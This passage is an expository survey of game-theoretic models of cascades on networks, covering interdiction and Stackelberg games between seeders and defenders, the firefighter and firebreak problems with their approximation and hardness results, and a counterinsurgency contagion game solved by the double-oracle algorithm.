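# Stackelberg and Interdiction Games Between Cascade Seeders and Network Defenders

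## How contagion on a network becomes a game between attacker and defender

Computer worms, rumours, diseases and power failures all spread along the connections in a network. This spread is called a cascade, and it happens step by step as affected nodes cause their neighbours to become affected. When an attacker starts a cascade on purpose and a defender has limited means of containing it, the situation is a game in the mathematical sense, because each player chooses from a set of permitted moves and the result depends on both choices.

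The attacker, or seeder, picks the nodes where the cascade starts and wants it to grow large. The defender spends a limited budget to keep it small, most often by protecting nodes. Researchers came to these games from different problems, including bombing railways, scheduling airport police and marketing new products, and they have not settled on one set of rules. In some versions the defender must act first and in full view, while in others the defender acts in secret or only after the cascade has begun. These differences can change the damage considerably, even on a network of four nodes.

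### The network and how things spread on it

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. For example, two computers that exchange files are two nodes joined by an edge. A seed is a node that the attacker compromises directly, such as an employee account captured by a phishing email. A budget is the maximum number of nodes a player may pick, so a hospital with fifty doses of vaccine has a protection budget of fifty. A protected node is one the cascade cannot affect, such as a vaccinated nurse.

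Models differ in what protection does. In the strong sense, the attacker cannot seed a protected node and the cascade cannot pass through it. Tanınmış and Sinnl (2021), in *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games*, use a weaker sense, in which the attacker cannot seed a protected node, but the node can still catch the cascade from a neighbour and pass it on. For example, locking a server room stops an intruder from starting a worm there, but the worm can still arrive over the cable.

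Two models of spread dominate the literature, and Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, give the usual definitions of both. Under the independent cascade, each newly affected node gets one chance to affect each neighbour, with a fixed probability. If Ann has influenza and the probability on her edge to Ben is 0.3, she has a single 30% chance of infecting him, and if she doesn't infect him then, she never will. Under a threshold model, a node becomes affected once enough of its neighbours are. In the linear version, each neighbour has a weight, and the node becomes affected when the weights of its affected neighbours add up to at least its threshold. A worker with a threshold of 0.5 and four friends of weight 0.25 joins a strike once two of the friends have joined. Because the thresholds are usually unknown, Kempe and colleagues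 draw them at random between 0 and 1. In both models, affected nodes stay affected, and the process stops after a step with no new cases.

Under the independent cascade, one contact can be enough to infect a node, so a defender who shields only some of the node's neighbours improves its odds but cannot guarantee its safety. Shielding a few neighbours can be enough to guarantee it under a threshold rule with known thresholds.

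### Payoffs and the basic problem

Most of these games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker's payoff is the expected spread, the average number of nodes affected by the end, and the defender's payoff is the negative of that number. Tsai, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) use these payoffs in *Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-Based Domains* to model a contest for the support of local leaders in Afghanistan. Zero-sum payoffs rest on a strong assumption about motive, that the attacker cares only about damage. Real attackers may also care about the cost of mounting an attack or the propaganda value of a target, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. The zero-sum attacker is the worst case, and other kinds of attacker may call for different defences.

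Write P for the set of protected nodes, b for the defender's budget, S for the set of seeds and k for the attacker's budget. Let σ(S, P) be the expected spread from S when the defender has protected P, counting any seed that lands on a protected node as wasted. The basic problem is then:

min over P with |P| ≤ b of [ max over S with |S| ≤ k of σ(S, P) ]

For any set of protections P, the attacker chooses the seeds that do the most harm. The defender anticipates this and chooses the P that minimises that harm. Tanınmış and Sinnl write a family of problems in this form, with influence on a network as one of several objectives, and call them by their standard name, interdiction games. Interdiction means spending a budget to deny an opponent nodes, edges or moves before the opponent optimises.

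A bilevel problem is an optimisation problem that contains another one, solved by a player who moves later. Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, trace the form to Stackelberg games, in which one player commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing. In the textbook example from economics, one firm fixes its output, and a rival sees that output before setting its own.

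The formula assumes that the attacker knows exactly which nodes the defender has protected, because the attacker's maximum comes after the defender's choice and depends on it. If the defender can hide that choice, the formula no longer describes the game.

### Two pairs of nodes

Take four nodes in two separate pairs, A–B and C–D. The defender can protect one node, in the strong sense. The attacker can seed one node, and the cascade crosses an edge with certainty. The losses are as follows:

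| | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Seed D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Protect B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Protect C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Protect D | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose first that the defender protects a fixed node and the attacker can see which. If the node is A, the attacker seeds C in the other pair and takes both C and D. Every row of the table contains a 2, so the defender loses 2 nodes whichever node it protects, the same as with no protection.

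Now suppose the defender protects one of the four nodes at random, each with probability 1/4, and keeps the choice secret. A random choice with set probabilities like this is called a mixed strategy, while a single fixed choice is a pure strategy. If the attacker seeds A, there is a 1/4 chance that A is protected and the loss is 0, a 1/4 chance that B is protected and only A falls, and a 1/2 chance that the protected node is in the other pair and both A and B fall. The expected loss is 0 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, and by symmetry it is the same for any other seed.

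The defender cannot do better than protecting a node chosen uniformly at random. If the attacker also seeds a node uniformly at random, then whichever node the defender protects, the seed hits that node a quarter of the time, its partner a quarter of the time and the other pair half the time, so the average loss is again 1.25 nodes. The attacker can therefore force an average loss of 1.25 whatever the defender does, which is also the most the defender loses by choosing uniformly, so neither side can guarantee a better result. Uneven draws are worse for the defender. If the defender tosses a coin to protect A or C, each pair is equally likely to contain the protected node, but the attacker can seed B, which infects 1 node when A is protected and 2 when C is, or 1.5 on average.

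In the final case, the defender waits until the seed is in place. The attacker seeds A, the defender sees it and protects B, and the loss is 1. The loss cannot be lower because the defender cannot save the seed itself.

With the same network and budgets, the defender loses 2 nodes when the protection is visible, 1.25 when it is drawn in secret, and 1 when the defender waits to see the seed. Hiding the choice therefore saves three quarters of a node, and being able to respond to the seed saves a further quarter. Whether waiting beats the secret draw depends on how easily the cascade spreads. If it crosses an edge with probability p, visible protection loses 1 + p nodes, the secret draw loses 3/4 + p/2, and waiting still loses 1. At p = 0.2, the secret draw loses 0.85 nodes and is better than waiting, because a guard posted in advance sometimes stops the seed altogether and a late response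 has little spread to prevent. The two are equal at p = 1/2, and waiting is better above that.

The meaning of protection matters about as much. If protection only prevents a node from being seeded, and spread is certain, the uniform secret draw loses 1.5, because guarding B no longer helps when the attacker starts at A. Waiting becomes useless because, once the defender sees the seed at A, preventing seeding at B doesn't stop the spread, and both nodes fall.

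### Announcing the odds

Suppose the defender moves first by publishing the probabilities, a quarter for each node, and hides only the outcome of the draw. The attacker gains nothing from seeing them, because every seed then yields 1.25 on average, the same amount the attacker could secure if both sides chose simultaneously.

This holds in every finite zero-sum game between two players because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. If the defender commits to odds first and the attacker then plays a best response (the choice that does best against a given strategy), the defender can hold the loss down to some number. If the attacker commits first instead, the attacker can push the loss up to some number. By the theorem, these two numbers are equal. The loss when both players move at once must lie between them, so it is the same number, called the value of the game.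 *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player can safely announce that they will play each move a third of the time, though announcing "rock" would be foolish.

Conitzer also warns against confusing committing to odds with tossing a coin and then publicly committing to the result. In the second case, the opponent sees the result before moving and responds to it, so the randomness gives no advantage. In the two pairs, a defender who draws a node at random and then visibly posts a guard there loses 2 nodes every time.

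In intermediate cases, some information about the choice leaks. *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) studies a player who knows the opponent's odds and also receives a noisy signal of the action the opponent took. If the signal is unrelated to the action, the game is the ordinary one with announced odds. If an informer reveals the protected node to the attacker half the time and is silent otherwise, the expected loss is the average of 2 and 1.25, or 1.625.

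*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual reason for assuming that a defender can commit, which is that the defender can build a reputation for choosing its actions with particular probabilities. This is plausible for guards who patrol every day, but less so for a network that will face one attack. In a zero-sum game this doubt doesn't matter, because commitment neither helps nor hurts.

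Once the payoffs stop being exact opposites, it matters again whether the attacker can observe the defender's commitment. In a small example from Conitzer, a player earns 1 when both sides move at once, 2 by committing to a single action, and up to 2.5 by committing to probabilities over actions. For a large class of guarding problems, Korzhyk and colleagues proved that if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once. The defender can therefore play it without knowing whether the attacker is watching. But this guarantee fails when the attacker can strike several targets together, as an attacker with several seeds does. Cascade games therefore depend more on the zero-sum assumption than the older guarding games did.

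### Why the computing is hard

A game on four nodes fits in a small table. In an example from Tsai and colleagues with 1,000 nodes and 50 picks per player, each player has about 10^85 pure strategies. The best odds for choosing among them come from a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly relative to its size, but this one would need an entry for every pair of strategies. The double-oracle algorithm avoids building the full table by adding entries only where they are needed.

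Choosing the best seeds is hard even without a defender. Kempe and colleagues proved that picking the k best seeds is NP-hard under both the independent cascade and the linear threshold model. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the input rather than exponentially. Conitzer says that computer scientists generally stop looking for an efficient exact method after a result like this. Even computing the expected spread from one set of seeds exactly is intractable in general, so researchers simulate the cascade thousands of times and take the average.

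The attacker can still get close to the best spread because seeds have diminishing returns. A function of sets is submodular if adding an item to a large set raises its value by no more than adding the same item to a smaller set inside it. In the two pairs with nothing protected, A adds two nodes as the first seed but none if B is already a seed. Kempe and colleagues showed that expected spread is submodular in both models. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the seed that raises expected spread most until the budget runs out, therefore always reaches at least about 63 per cent of the best possible spread. The exact figure is 1 − 1/e, less an arbitrarily small error. This is the method's approximation ratio, the guaranteed worst-case ratio between an algorithm's result and the best possible result. Kempe and colleagues also proved that guaranteeing any better ratio for the independent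 cascade is NP-hard.

The guarantee depends on how the modeller treats thresholds. Kempe and colleagues obtain it by drawing thresholds at random. They also showed that the attacker's problem is harder when thresholds are fixed at known values, because it is then NP-hard to approximate the best solution even to within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes.

The greedy method guarantees the attacker at least 63 per cent of the maximum spread, so a defender who uses it to test a set of protections may underestimate the worst case. If the method finds a spread of 100 nodes, the true worst case could be as high as 158. The guarantee also covers only the inner maximum. The outer problem, choosing P to make that maximum small, is a harder kind of problem because checking a proposed set of protections requires solving an NP-hard problem. Games with a third move are higher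 still in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP.

### Where the games came from

Interdiction is a military term, and the oldest work in the subject is about railways. Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, describes a secret report that the mathematician Ted Harris and Frank Ross, a retired general, wrote for the US Air Force in October 1955 on the rail network of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. They treated railway districts as nodes and the capacity between neighbouring districts as edges, which gave 44 nodes and 105 edges. Then they looked for the set of links with the least total capacity whose loss would cut the Soviet Union off from its satellites. They found a cut with a capacity of 163,000 tons and a way to send exactly that much across the network. No flow can exceed the capacity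 of a cut it must cross, so the match proved both figures optimal. The 1.25 in the two pairs has the same type of proof, in which a strategy for each side gives the same number. The Pentagon declassified the report in 1999, at Schrijver's request. By then the civilian problem that grew out of it, finding the largest flow through a network, had long been a standard part of mathematics.

During the Vietnam War, interdiction research turned to the attacker's limited budget. In *Optimal allocation of air strikes for interdiction of a transportation network*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Mustin (1967) worked out how to divide a limited number of sorties across a supply network to cut its capacity most. McMasters and Mustin (1970) published an algorithm for the problem in *Optimal interdiction of a supply network*. Wollmer (1969) allowed for repair in *Algorithms for Targeting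 Strikes in a Lines-of-Communication (LOC) Network*, which came out of a joint study group on Southeast Asia. He scored a strike by the cost of repairing the link plus the extra transport cost during the repair. For several strikes, he knew no exact method except trying every combination, so he chose them one at a time, always taking the most valuable next. This is greedy selection again, but without the 63 per cent guarantee.

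In this early work the supplier sees the damage and reroutes around it. The fight against drug smuggling suggested a different order of play. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, a smuggler picks a route while an inspector picks one link to watch, and both choose at random to be unpredictable. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) covers the large field that has grown up since. The interdictor in this literature is often the aggressor, as with the bombers, whereas in a cascade game it is usually the defender. In *Stackelberg Games with k-Submodular Function under Distributional Risk-Receptiveness and Robustness* (Park and Bansal, 2024), for example, an attacker knocks out possible sensor sites and the defender places sensors at the sites that remain.

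Security games, the models of guarding that Korzhyk and colleagues analyse, have been used to randomise real defences. A program called ARMOR scheduled police road checkpoints and dog patrols of the terminals at Los Angeles International Airport. Another, IRIS, assigned US air marshals to flights. In both, the defender commits to probabilities of guarding each target, assuming that attackers will study the pattern before they strike. In these games, however, an attack on one target does not spread to others.

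Models of contagion came from sociology and marketing. Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling were among the first to model people who act once enough others have acted. Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson later asked which customers a company should win over first if it wants to spread its product by word of mouth. Kempe and colleagues turned that question into influence maximisation, the search for the k best seeds, and an attacker who wants a large cascade faces the same problem. Other researchers then studied how to block a harmful cascade, but according to Tsai and colleagues, they had worked out only one side's best response to a known opponent. Tsai and colleagues combined the blocking problem with security games and let both sides randomise. Randomising has a practical use in a counterinsurgency campaign, where the defender sends teams to visit local leaders and an enemy who can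 predict the visits can ambush the teams.

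## The firefighter problem: containing a spread already under way

In the example with two pairs of nodes, a defender who waits to see the seed sometimes does better than with any defence made in advance. The firefighter problem extends this case to a cascade that runs for many steps. The defender knows where the fire started and adds protection at every step as it spreads. Bert Hartnell introduced the problem at a conference in Manitoba in 1995, and researchers have since used it as a simple model of epidemics, computer viruses and rumours.

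In the firefighter problem, as described by Duffy (2011) in *A collection of algorithmic and complexity results*, a fire starts at a node at step 0. At each later step, the defender protects up to B nodes that are not burning, and then the fire spreads to every unprotected neighbour of a burning node. Burning nodes keep burning and protected nodes never burn. The game ends when the fire can no longer spread. The spread is an independent cascade with probability 1 on every edge, so a defender with enough computing power could plan every move at the outset.

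The defender may want to save as many nodes as possible with a fixed B, usually B = 1, or to find the smallest B that keeps a given set of nodes, such as the hospitals on a power network, from burning. These two goals lead to different algorithms and guarantees.

### Saving the most nodes on a tree

Most of the algorithms are for trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. On a tree, only one path leads from the fire to any node, so protecting a node also saves everything beyond it. The defender should therefore always protect a node next to the fire, because moving a protection closer to the fire along the path saves at least as much. *The Firefighter problem on graph classes* (Fomin, Heggernes and van Leeuwen, 2016) showed that on any graph, a defender who may keep unused firefighters in reserve saves exactly as many nodes as one who must place them at once.

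A fire starts at the root r of a ten-node tree. The root has two children, a and b. Node a has one child, c, which has three leaves (nodes with no children). Node b has three leaves of its own. The defender protects one node per step.

The defender saves more nodes by protecting b first, even though the branch at a has five nodes and the branch at b has four. The fire then takes a, but the defender can protect c and save it with its three leaves, for a total of 8 nodes saved. If the defender protects a first, the fire takes b, and the defender can save only one of b's three leaves, for a total of 6. Waiting a step to defend the branch at a loses only one node, compared with three for the branch at b.

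The greedy method always protects the node whose protection saves the most nodes. Hartnell and Li proved that on a tree it saves at least half as many nodes as the best strategy. The nodes that the best strategy saves fall into two groups, those that greedy play also saves and those that burn under greedy play. The first group is at most as large as the greedy total. If the best strategy's move at step t saves nodes in the second group, the greedy defender could have made the same move, since only one path leads to the protected node and the fire had not yet arrived. The greedy defender instead chose a node that saved at least as many. Summed over all steps, the second group is therefore also at most as large as the greedy total, so the best strategy saves at most twice as many nodes as the greedy method.

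The factor of one half cannot be improved. Duffy describes a family of trees in which the fire starts between a long path and a slightly smaller hub with many leaves. Greedy play saves the path and then one leaf, while the best strategy protects the hub and then cuts the path one node further along. When the family's parameter k is 100, greedy play saves 101 nodes and the best strategy saves 198. Protecting the neighbour with the most connections guarantees no fixed share of the best total. Duffy built trees on which the share saved by that rule shrinks to zero as the tree grows.

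### Linear programming and the approximation scheme

Letting the defender protect fractions of nodes gives a better guarantee. Let x be the fraction of a node that the defender protects, and let w be the number of nodes saved by protecting it fully. A linear program maximises the sum of x times w while keeping the total fraction on any path from the root to a leaf to at most 1, and the total at each distance from the root to at most B.

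A firefighter can't be split between nodes, so the fractions in the linear program's solution have to be rounded. With B = 1, the defender can treat the fractions at each distance as probabilities and draw one node to protect from them. If the fractions on the path to a node add up to 1, the chance that every draw misses that path is at most 1/e, or about 37%, so the node survives with a probability of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Cai, Verbin and Yang obtained this ratio by rounding the linear program. The same ratio appears in influence maximisation for a related reason. On a tree, the number of saved nodes is a submodular function of the protected set, so general methods for submodular problems also reach this ratio.

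Rounding alone cannot do better, because on some trees the best fractional solution saves about 1.58 times as much as any real strategy can. *Firefighting on Trees Beyond Integrality Gaps* (Adjiashvili, Baggio and Zenklusen, 2016) gets past this limit with a polynomial-time algorithm that saves at least 1 − ε of the best possible total, for any chosen error ε.

The algorithm first shrinks the tree's depth to roughly the logarithm of its size by merging steps and pooling their firefighters, at a small loss. It then marks the heavy nodes, whose protection would save a large part of the tree. After some pruning, the heavy nodes form a simple subtree that divides into a logarithmic number of short paths. For each path, the algorithm guesses whether the best strategy protects a node on it. A logarithmic number of yes-or-no guesses gives only polynomially many combinations, so the algorithm can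 try them all and solve a linear program for each. When the guesses are right, rounding the linear program's solution goes wrong in only a few places, and each error reduces the number of nodes saved only slightly.

The scheme is mainly of theoretical interest because the number of combinations grows as the size of the tree raised to a power proportional to 1/ε³, which is 1,000 at an error of 10%. Researchers use integer programs to find exact answers on small graphs. *Distance-Restricted Firefighting on Finite Graphs* (Burgess, Hawkin and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Develin and Hartke that has one yes-or-no variable for whether each node is burning at each step and another for whether it is protected.

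### How hard the problem is

Finbow, King, MacGillivray and Rizzi proved that saving the most nodes is NP-hard even on trees in which no node has more than three neighbours. But on any graph with that degree limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the fire starts at a node with at most two neighbours. The defender protects one neighbour, the fire spreads to the other, and from then on it has at most two ways forward. By blocking one each time, the defender can steer the fire along a single path and choose where it ends. If the starting node has three neighbours, the fire spreads to two of them at once, and one firefighter cannot steer both branches.

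The problem is much harder to approximate on general graphs. Anshelevich, Chakrabarty, Hate and Swamy proved that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to approximate the number of saved nodes within a factor of n^(1−ε), where n is the number of nodes. No answer can be off by much more than a factor of n, so this rules out almost any useful guarantee. The difficulty comes from cycles. On a ring of nodes, protecting one neighbour of the fire saves only that neighbour, because the fire spreads round the other way. Protecting a second node on the other side then saves every node between the two, so the second protection saves far more nodes than the first, the opposite of diminishing returns.

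The problem is still easy on some graphs with many cycles. Fomin and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms for several classes, including interval graphs, whose nodes are stretches of a line, joined when they overlap. But they proved the problem NP-hard on unit disk graphs, where the nodes are instead equal circles in the plane.

### The smallest sufficient budget

On a tree, protecting any given set of nodes reduces to protecting all the leaves of a suitably trimmed tree. In the ten-node example, B = 1 is enough to save all six leaves by protecting b and then c, although the greedy order loses two of them.

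With one firefighter per step, the defender in effect picks one node at each distance from the root, and together the picks must block every path to a leaf. Each pick determines which branches still need blocking later. King and MacGillivray encoded a known NP-complete problem as a tree in which one firefighter per step can save every leaf exactly when the problem has a solution. Deciding whether B = 1 is enough is therefore NP-hard, even on trees of maximum degree three. Budgets are whole numbers, so an algorithm that always stayed below twice the optimal budget would return 1 whenever 1 is enough. So no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 2 unless P = NP.

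For years the known algorithms had ratios well above that. Chalermsook and Chuzhoy achieved a ratio proportional to log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to get 1 or less. This number grows extremely slowly with n (with base-2 logarithms, it is 5 for n = 10^80). Adjiashvili and colleagues brought the ratio down to a constant, 12, and Rahgoshay and Salavatipour lowered it to just over 5. In December 2025, *Toward Optimal Approximations for Resource-Minimization for Fire Containment on Trees*, by Blauth, Nöbel and Zenklusen, reduced it to 2.

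The approximation starts from a version of the problem in which the defender can save fractions of a firefighter from step to step and use them once they add up to a whole one. An approximation scheme for this version finds a budget within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum. That budget must then be rounded up to a whole number of firefighters. If the true optimum is 1, the result is 2, which explains the factor of 2. If the optimum is 10 and ε is 0.1, the result is at most 11, so the loss is severe only for the smallest budgets.

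To solve the smoother version, Blauth and colleagues also compress the tree to logarithmic depth. Far from the root, the defender has accumulated many firefighters, and rounding a linear program loses almost nothing. Near the root, firefighters are scarce and the linear program is misleading, but there are so few levels that dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller subproblems, can find the exact optimum. To decide which leaves each part of the tree should handle, the algorithm repeatedly solves linear programs that narrow the options to a polynomial number of divisions, at least one of which is close to optimal.

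### Containing a fire on a grid

On an infinite grid, the question is whether the defender can ever stop the fire. Wang and Moeller proved that on the square grid, where each node has four neighbours, one firefighter per step cannot contain a fire that starts at a single node, but two per step can contain it within 8 steps, with 18 nodes burnt.

Whether a supply of between one and two firefighters per step can contain a fire depends on the average. Ng and Raff proved that any repeating schedule that averages more than 3/2 firefighters per step contains any finite fire. Feldheim and Hod proved in *3/2 firefighters are not enough* (2010) that the schedule 2, 1, 2, 1, …, which averages exactly 3/2, fails. An unhindered fire on this grid grows as a diamond with four advancing fronts, and a front stops only when the defender has blocked every threatened node on it. Feldheim and Hod showed that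 at or below this supply, at least three of the fronts advance at every step. The perimeter then grows by at least 3 per step and the defender's wall by only about 1.5, so the wall never encloses the fire.

If the fire can also move diagonally, giving each node eight neighbours, the threshold doubles to 3. *3/2 firefighters are not enough* gives a strategy for any supply above 3, which walls off the northern front, then the eastern, western and southern ones. When the supply is only just above the threshold, containment can take many steps and lose many nodes. With 3.1 firefighters per step and a fire that starts as a three-by-three block, the strategy takes about 1,500 steps to close the wall, which then surrounds a burnt rectangle of more than a million nodes. *The Pyro game* (2021) shows that, on the same grid, four firefighters per step can contain a fire from a single node by the end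 of step 8.

Fires are harder to contain in higher-dimensional grids. Develin and Hartke (2007), in *Fire Containment in Grids of Dimension Three and Higher*, proved that in a grid of d ≥ 3 dimensions, a defender needs 2d − 1 firefighters per step to contain a fire that starts at a single node. Each node has 2d neighbours, so the defender has to block all but one of them immediately.

### Not knowing how much help will come

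So far the defender has known in advance how many firefighters will be available at each step. *Firefighting on Trees* (Coupechoux, Demange and colleagues, 2019) studies the online version, in which the defender learns the number only as each step begins. An algorithm is c-competitive if it always saves at least 1/c of what a defender with full foresight would save.

On trees the greedy method is 2-competitive, and no online algorithm can guarantee better. Greedy play guarantees only half the optimum even when the schedule is known, so lack of foresight does surprisingly little harm. On graphs with cycles it can do much more. Hugen, Krekelberg and Liu (2025), in *Online Firefighting on Cactus Graphs*, proved that adding a single edge to a tree can raise the best possible ratio to the order of √n.

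The proof uses a ring with a tail, and the fire starts where the two meet. Suppose the tail has 10 nodes and the ring has 111, not counting the starting node. One firefighter arrives, and the defender must place it without knowing whether another will come. If the defender places it on the ring, no more arrive. The fire reaches the rest of the ring from the other side, so the defender saves only 1 node, where protecting the tail would have saved 10. If the defender places it on the tail, one more arrives at the next step. The defender then saves at most 11 nodes, while using both firefighters on the ring would have saved at least 110. Either way, the defender saves at most a tenth of what was possible.

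If firefighters always arrive in even numbers, Hugen and colleagues have a 3-competitive algorithm for every cactus graph (a graph in which no two cycles share an edge).

A similar problem arises on the square grid. Suppose that by some step N the defender has received 4N firefighters in total. *Online Firefighting on Grids* (Demange, Ellison and Gentilini, 2019) shows that a defender who knows N can always contain the fire by protecting the 4N nodes at distance N from the start, but one who does not know N can lose within five steps. An adversary sends one firefighter at step 1 and waits to see where the defender puts it. If it goes within distance 2 of the start, the adversary sends 19 more at step 5, when the defender needs 20. If it goes further away, the adversary sends 7 at step 2, when the defender needs 8. No more firefighters arrive, and the fire escapes through the gap. A total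 of 16N is enough even without knowing N, because the defender can abandon a broken ring and start another at twice the distance. A total of 4N is also enough if, once firefighters begin to arrive, at least one comes at every step, because the defender can then build a wall right beside the fire, where no firefighter is wasted.

### Protection that spreads

Some researchers hope to vaccinate wild bats against rabies with a vaccine that passes from animal to animal. Enright, Huggan and colleagues (2026) model such a vaccine in *The Infectious Vaccination Problem*. At each step, the vaccine first spreads from every vaccinated node to its unaffected neighbours. The defender then inoculates up to b more nodes, after which the contagion spreads.

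A spreading vaccine makes no difference on a tree, because it only reaches nodes that were already safe behind a protected one. On the square grid, it allows one inoculation per step to contain the contagion, which would fail if protection didn't spread. In an example from Enright and colleagues, the contagion starts at (0, 0) and the defender inoculates (1, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −4) in turn. When the vaccine spreads at step 5, the contagion can't reach any new nodes, and only 12 have been infected. On an n-dimensional grid, one inoculation per step contains the contagion by step n² + 1.

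When the vaccine also spreads, the problem remains NP-hard but is much easier to approximate. Anshelevich and colleagues showed that, on any graph, a polynomial-time algorithm can save at least 63% of the most that any strategy could save. Static protection must form a closed wall before it saves anything behind it. A spreading vaccine saves a node if it arrives no later than the contagion would, and a single inoculation can achieve this on its own. Inoculations therefore have diminishing returns, a property that the original problem loses on graphs with cycles.

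### When an adversary lights the fire

In Hartnell's game, the starting node is given. Burgess and colleagues describe the game as a contest between an arsonist, who picks the starting nodes, and a fire brigade. The attacker therefore commits first, which reverses the order of moves in the basic interdiction problem. The defender sees the starting nodes and responds, so the attacker looks for the ones that do the most damage against the defender's best response.

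In the ten-node tree, a fire at r or a burns 2 nodes if the defender plays well. A fire at b or c burns 4, because each has four neighbours and the defender can block only one before the rest catch fire. A fire at a leaf burns only the leaf. The arsonist therefore picks b or c. If the fire started at a random node, the average loss would be 1.8 nodes. The average share of nodes saved from a random start is called the surviving rate. With one seed, finding the worst start means solving one firefighter problem per node, which multiplies the computing time by at most n. With k seeds, the number of possible seed combinations soon becomes a larger obstacle than the firefighter problem itself.

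On an infinite grid every node looks the same, so the arsonist's only useful choice is how many fires to light and how to arrange them. In two dimensions, a defender with two firefighters per step can contain any finite outbreak. Develin and Hartke proved that in three or more dimensions no fixed number of firefighters per step can contain every finite outbreak, and that m² starting nodes are enough to defeat m firefighters per step.

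The defender's position is weaker still if it must act before the arsonist does. In *Orienting edges to fight fire in graphs* (2015), the defender prepares the network by making every edge one-way. If the starting node is known, the defender can trivially contain the fire by pointing all of that node's edges inwards. The problem is nontrivial only when the fire can start anywhere, because an edge that blocks a fire starting at one end lets through a fire starting at the other.

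### Placing all the protection at once

*The Firebreak Problem* (Barnetson, Burgess and colleagues, 2019) defines a problem in which the defender can respond only once. The defender sees where the fire starts and immediately protects k nodes. The fire then spreads without further interference to every node it can reach.

This is easy on a tree. The solution, given by Burgess (2021) in a talk also called *The Firebreak Problem*, is to protect the k neighbours of the fire with the largest branches. In the ten-node tree with k = 1, the defender protects a and saves 5 nodes. Greedy choice is optimal here because the defender no longer has to consider which branch can be protected later. In the firefighter problem, it loses two nodes on the same tree.

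The firebreak problem is easier than the firefighter problem on some graphs and harder on others. It is harder on split graphs, which consist of a group of nodes all joined to one another and a second group with no edges among themselves. Fomin and colleagues solve the one-firefighter problem on these graphs in time proportional to their size. The fire crosses the whole graph in a few steps, so the defender protects at most three nodes and has few options to compare. Barnetson and colleagues proved that the firebreak problem is NP-hard on the same graphs, because k can be large, which makes the number of possible sets enormous. The firebreak problem is easy if every node has at most some fixed number of neighbours, because k is either large enough to surround the starting node or so small that a computer can try every set.

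The difficulty on trees thus comes from the timing of the moves, and limiting the firefighters' movement can remove it. Burgess and colleagues study firefighters who can travel only a fixed distance per step and cannot pass through the fire. On a tree where the fire starts at a single node, each firefighter must stay in the branch where it begins, because reaching another would mean crossing the burning root. The best strategy is again to protect the largest branches, which an algorithm can find in time proportional to the size of the tree. This version is still NP-hard on general graphs.

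Uncertainty about where the fire starts makes the problem hard even on very simple networks. *A graph theoretical approach to the firebreak locating problem* (2021) gives each node a value and a probability of catching fire by itself, and each edge a cost for placing a firebreak on it. Choosing the best firebreaks within a budget is NP-hard even on a star, a single hub joined to any number of leaves. The proof converts the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums into a firebreak problem. The number problem is hard only when the numbers are very large, but the firebreak problem stays hard with small values and costs on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, even if no node has more than five neighbours.

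## The counterinsurgency contagion game and its double-oracle solution

In the game from *Security Games for Controlling Contagion* (Tsai, Nguyen and Tambe, 2012), two sides compete for the support of local leaders in Afghanistan. Each side chooses which leaders to approach without seeing the other's choice, whereas the defender in the firefighter problem knows where the cascade started before moving. The counterinsurgency defender also cannot make leaders immune, so it can only win them over and rely on them to persuade others before the attacker's supporters do.

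### The rules

Each node is a leader, and each edge carries the probability that one of the leaders it connects will persuade the other. The attacker and the defender each pick a fixed number of leaders, and a coin toss decides who gets any leader they both pick. Two independent cascades then run at the same time among the undecided leaders. A coin toss again settles ties, and leaders never change sides. The game is zero-sum and counts only the leaders the attacker wins, so a leader who stays undecided is worth as much to the defender as one who joins the defender's side.

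An earlier study mapped one Afghan district as a network of 73 nodes. Tsai and colleagues estimate from the army's unit assignments that 5 to 30 teams would be responsible for a network of 300 to 500 leaders.

On a very small network, a rival cause blocks less than the strong protection described earlier. In the example with two pairs, A–B and C–D, each side picks one node and spread is certain. If both sides pick A, the winner of the coin toss takes the whole pair, so the attacker gets 1 node on average instead of 0. If they pick different nodes in the same pair, the attacker gets 1, and if they pick different pairs, it gets 2. A defender who picks at random loses 1.5 nodes on average, compared with 1.25 under strong protection. On larger networks the rival cause has an advantage because, like the spreading vaccine, it can reach nodes that the defender never picked.

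### Why nobody can write out the whole game

With 1,000 leaders and 50 picks per side, each side has about 10^85 strategies, so the payoff table is far too large to write out. Even a single entry is hard to compute. Each edge either transmits influence or doesn't, so a network with m edges has 2^m possible outcomes, and the exact payoff is an average over all of them. Computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Chen and colleagues proved this for a cascade without an opponent, the special case where the defender has no picks. Tsai and colleagues therefore estimate each entry from 10,000 to 20,000 simulations.

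### The double-oracle algorithm, step by step

The double-oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, starts with a tiny version of the game and enlarges it only where necessary. Each round has three steps:

1. Solve the small game with a linear program, which gives a mixed strategy for each side.
2. Call each side's oracle, a subroutine that searches all the strategies in the full game for the best response to the opponent's current mix.
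3. Add the two responses to the small game and repeat. If neither improves on the current mixes, stop.

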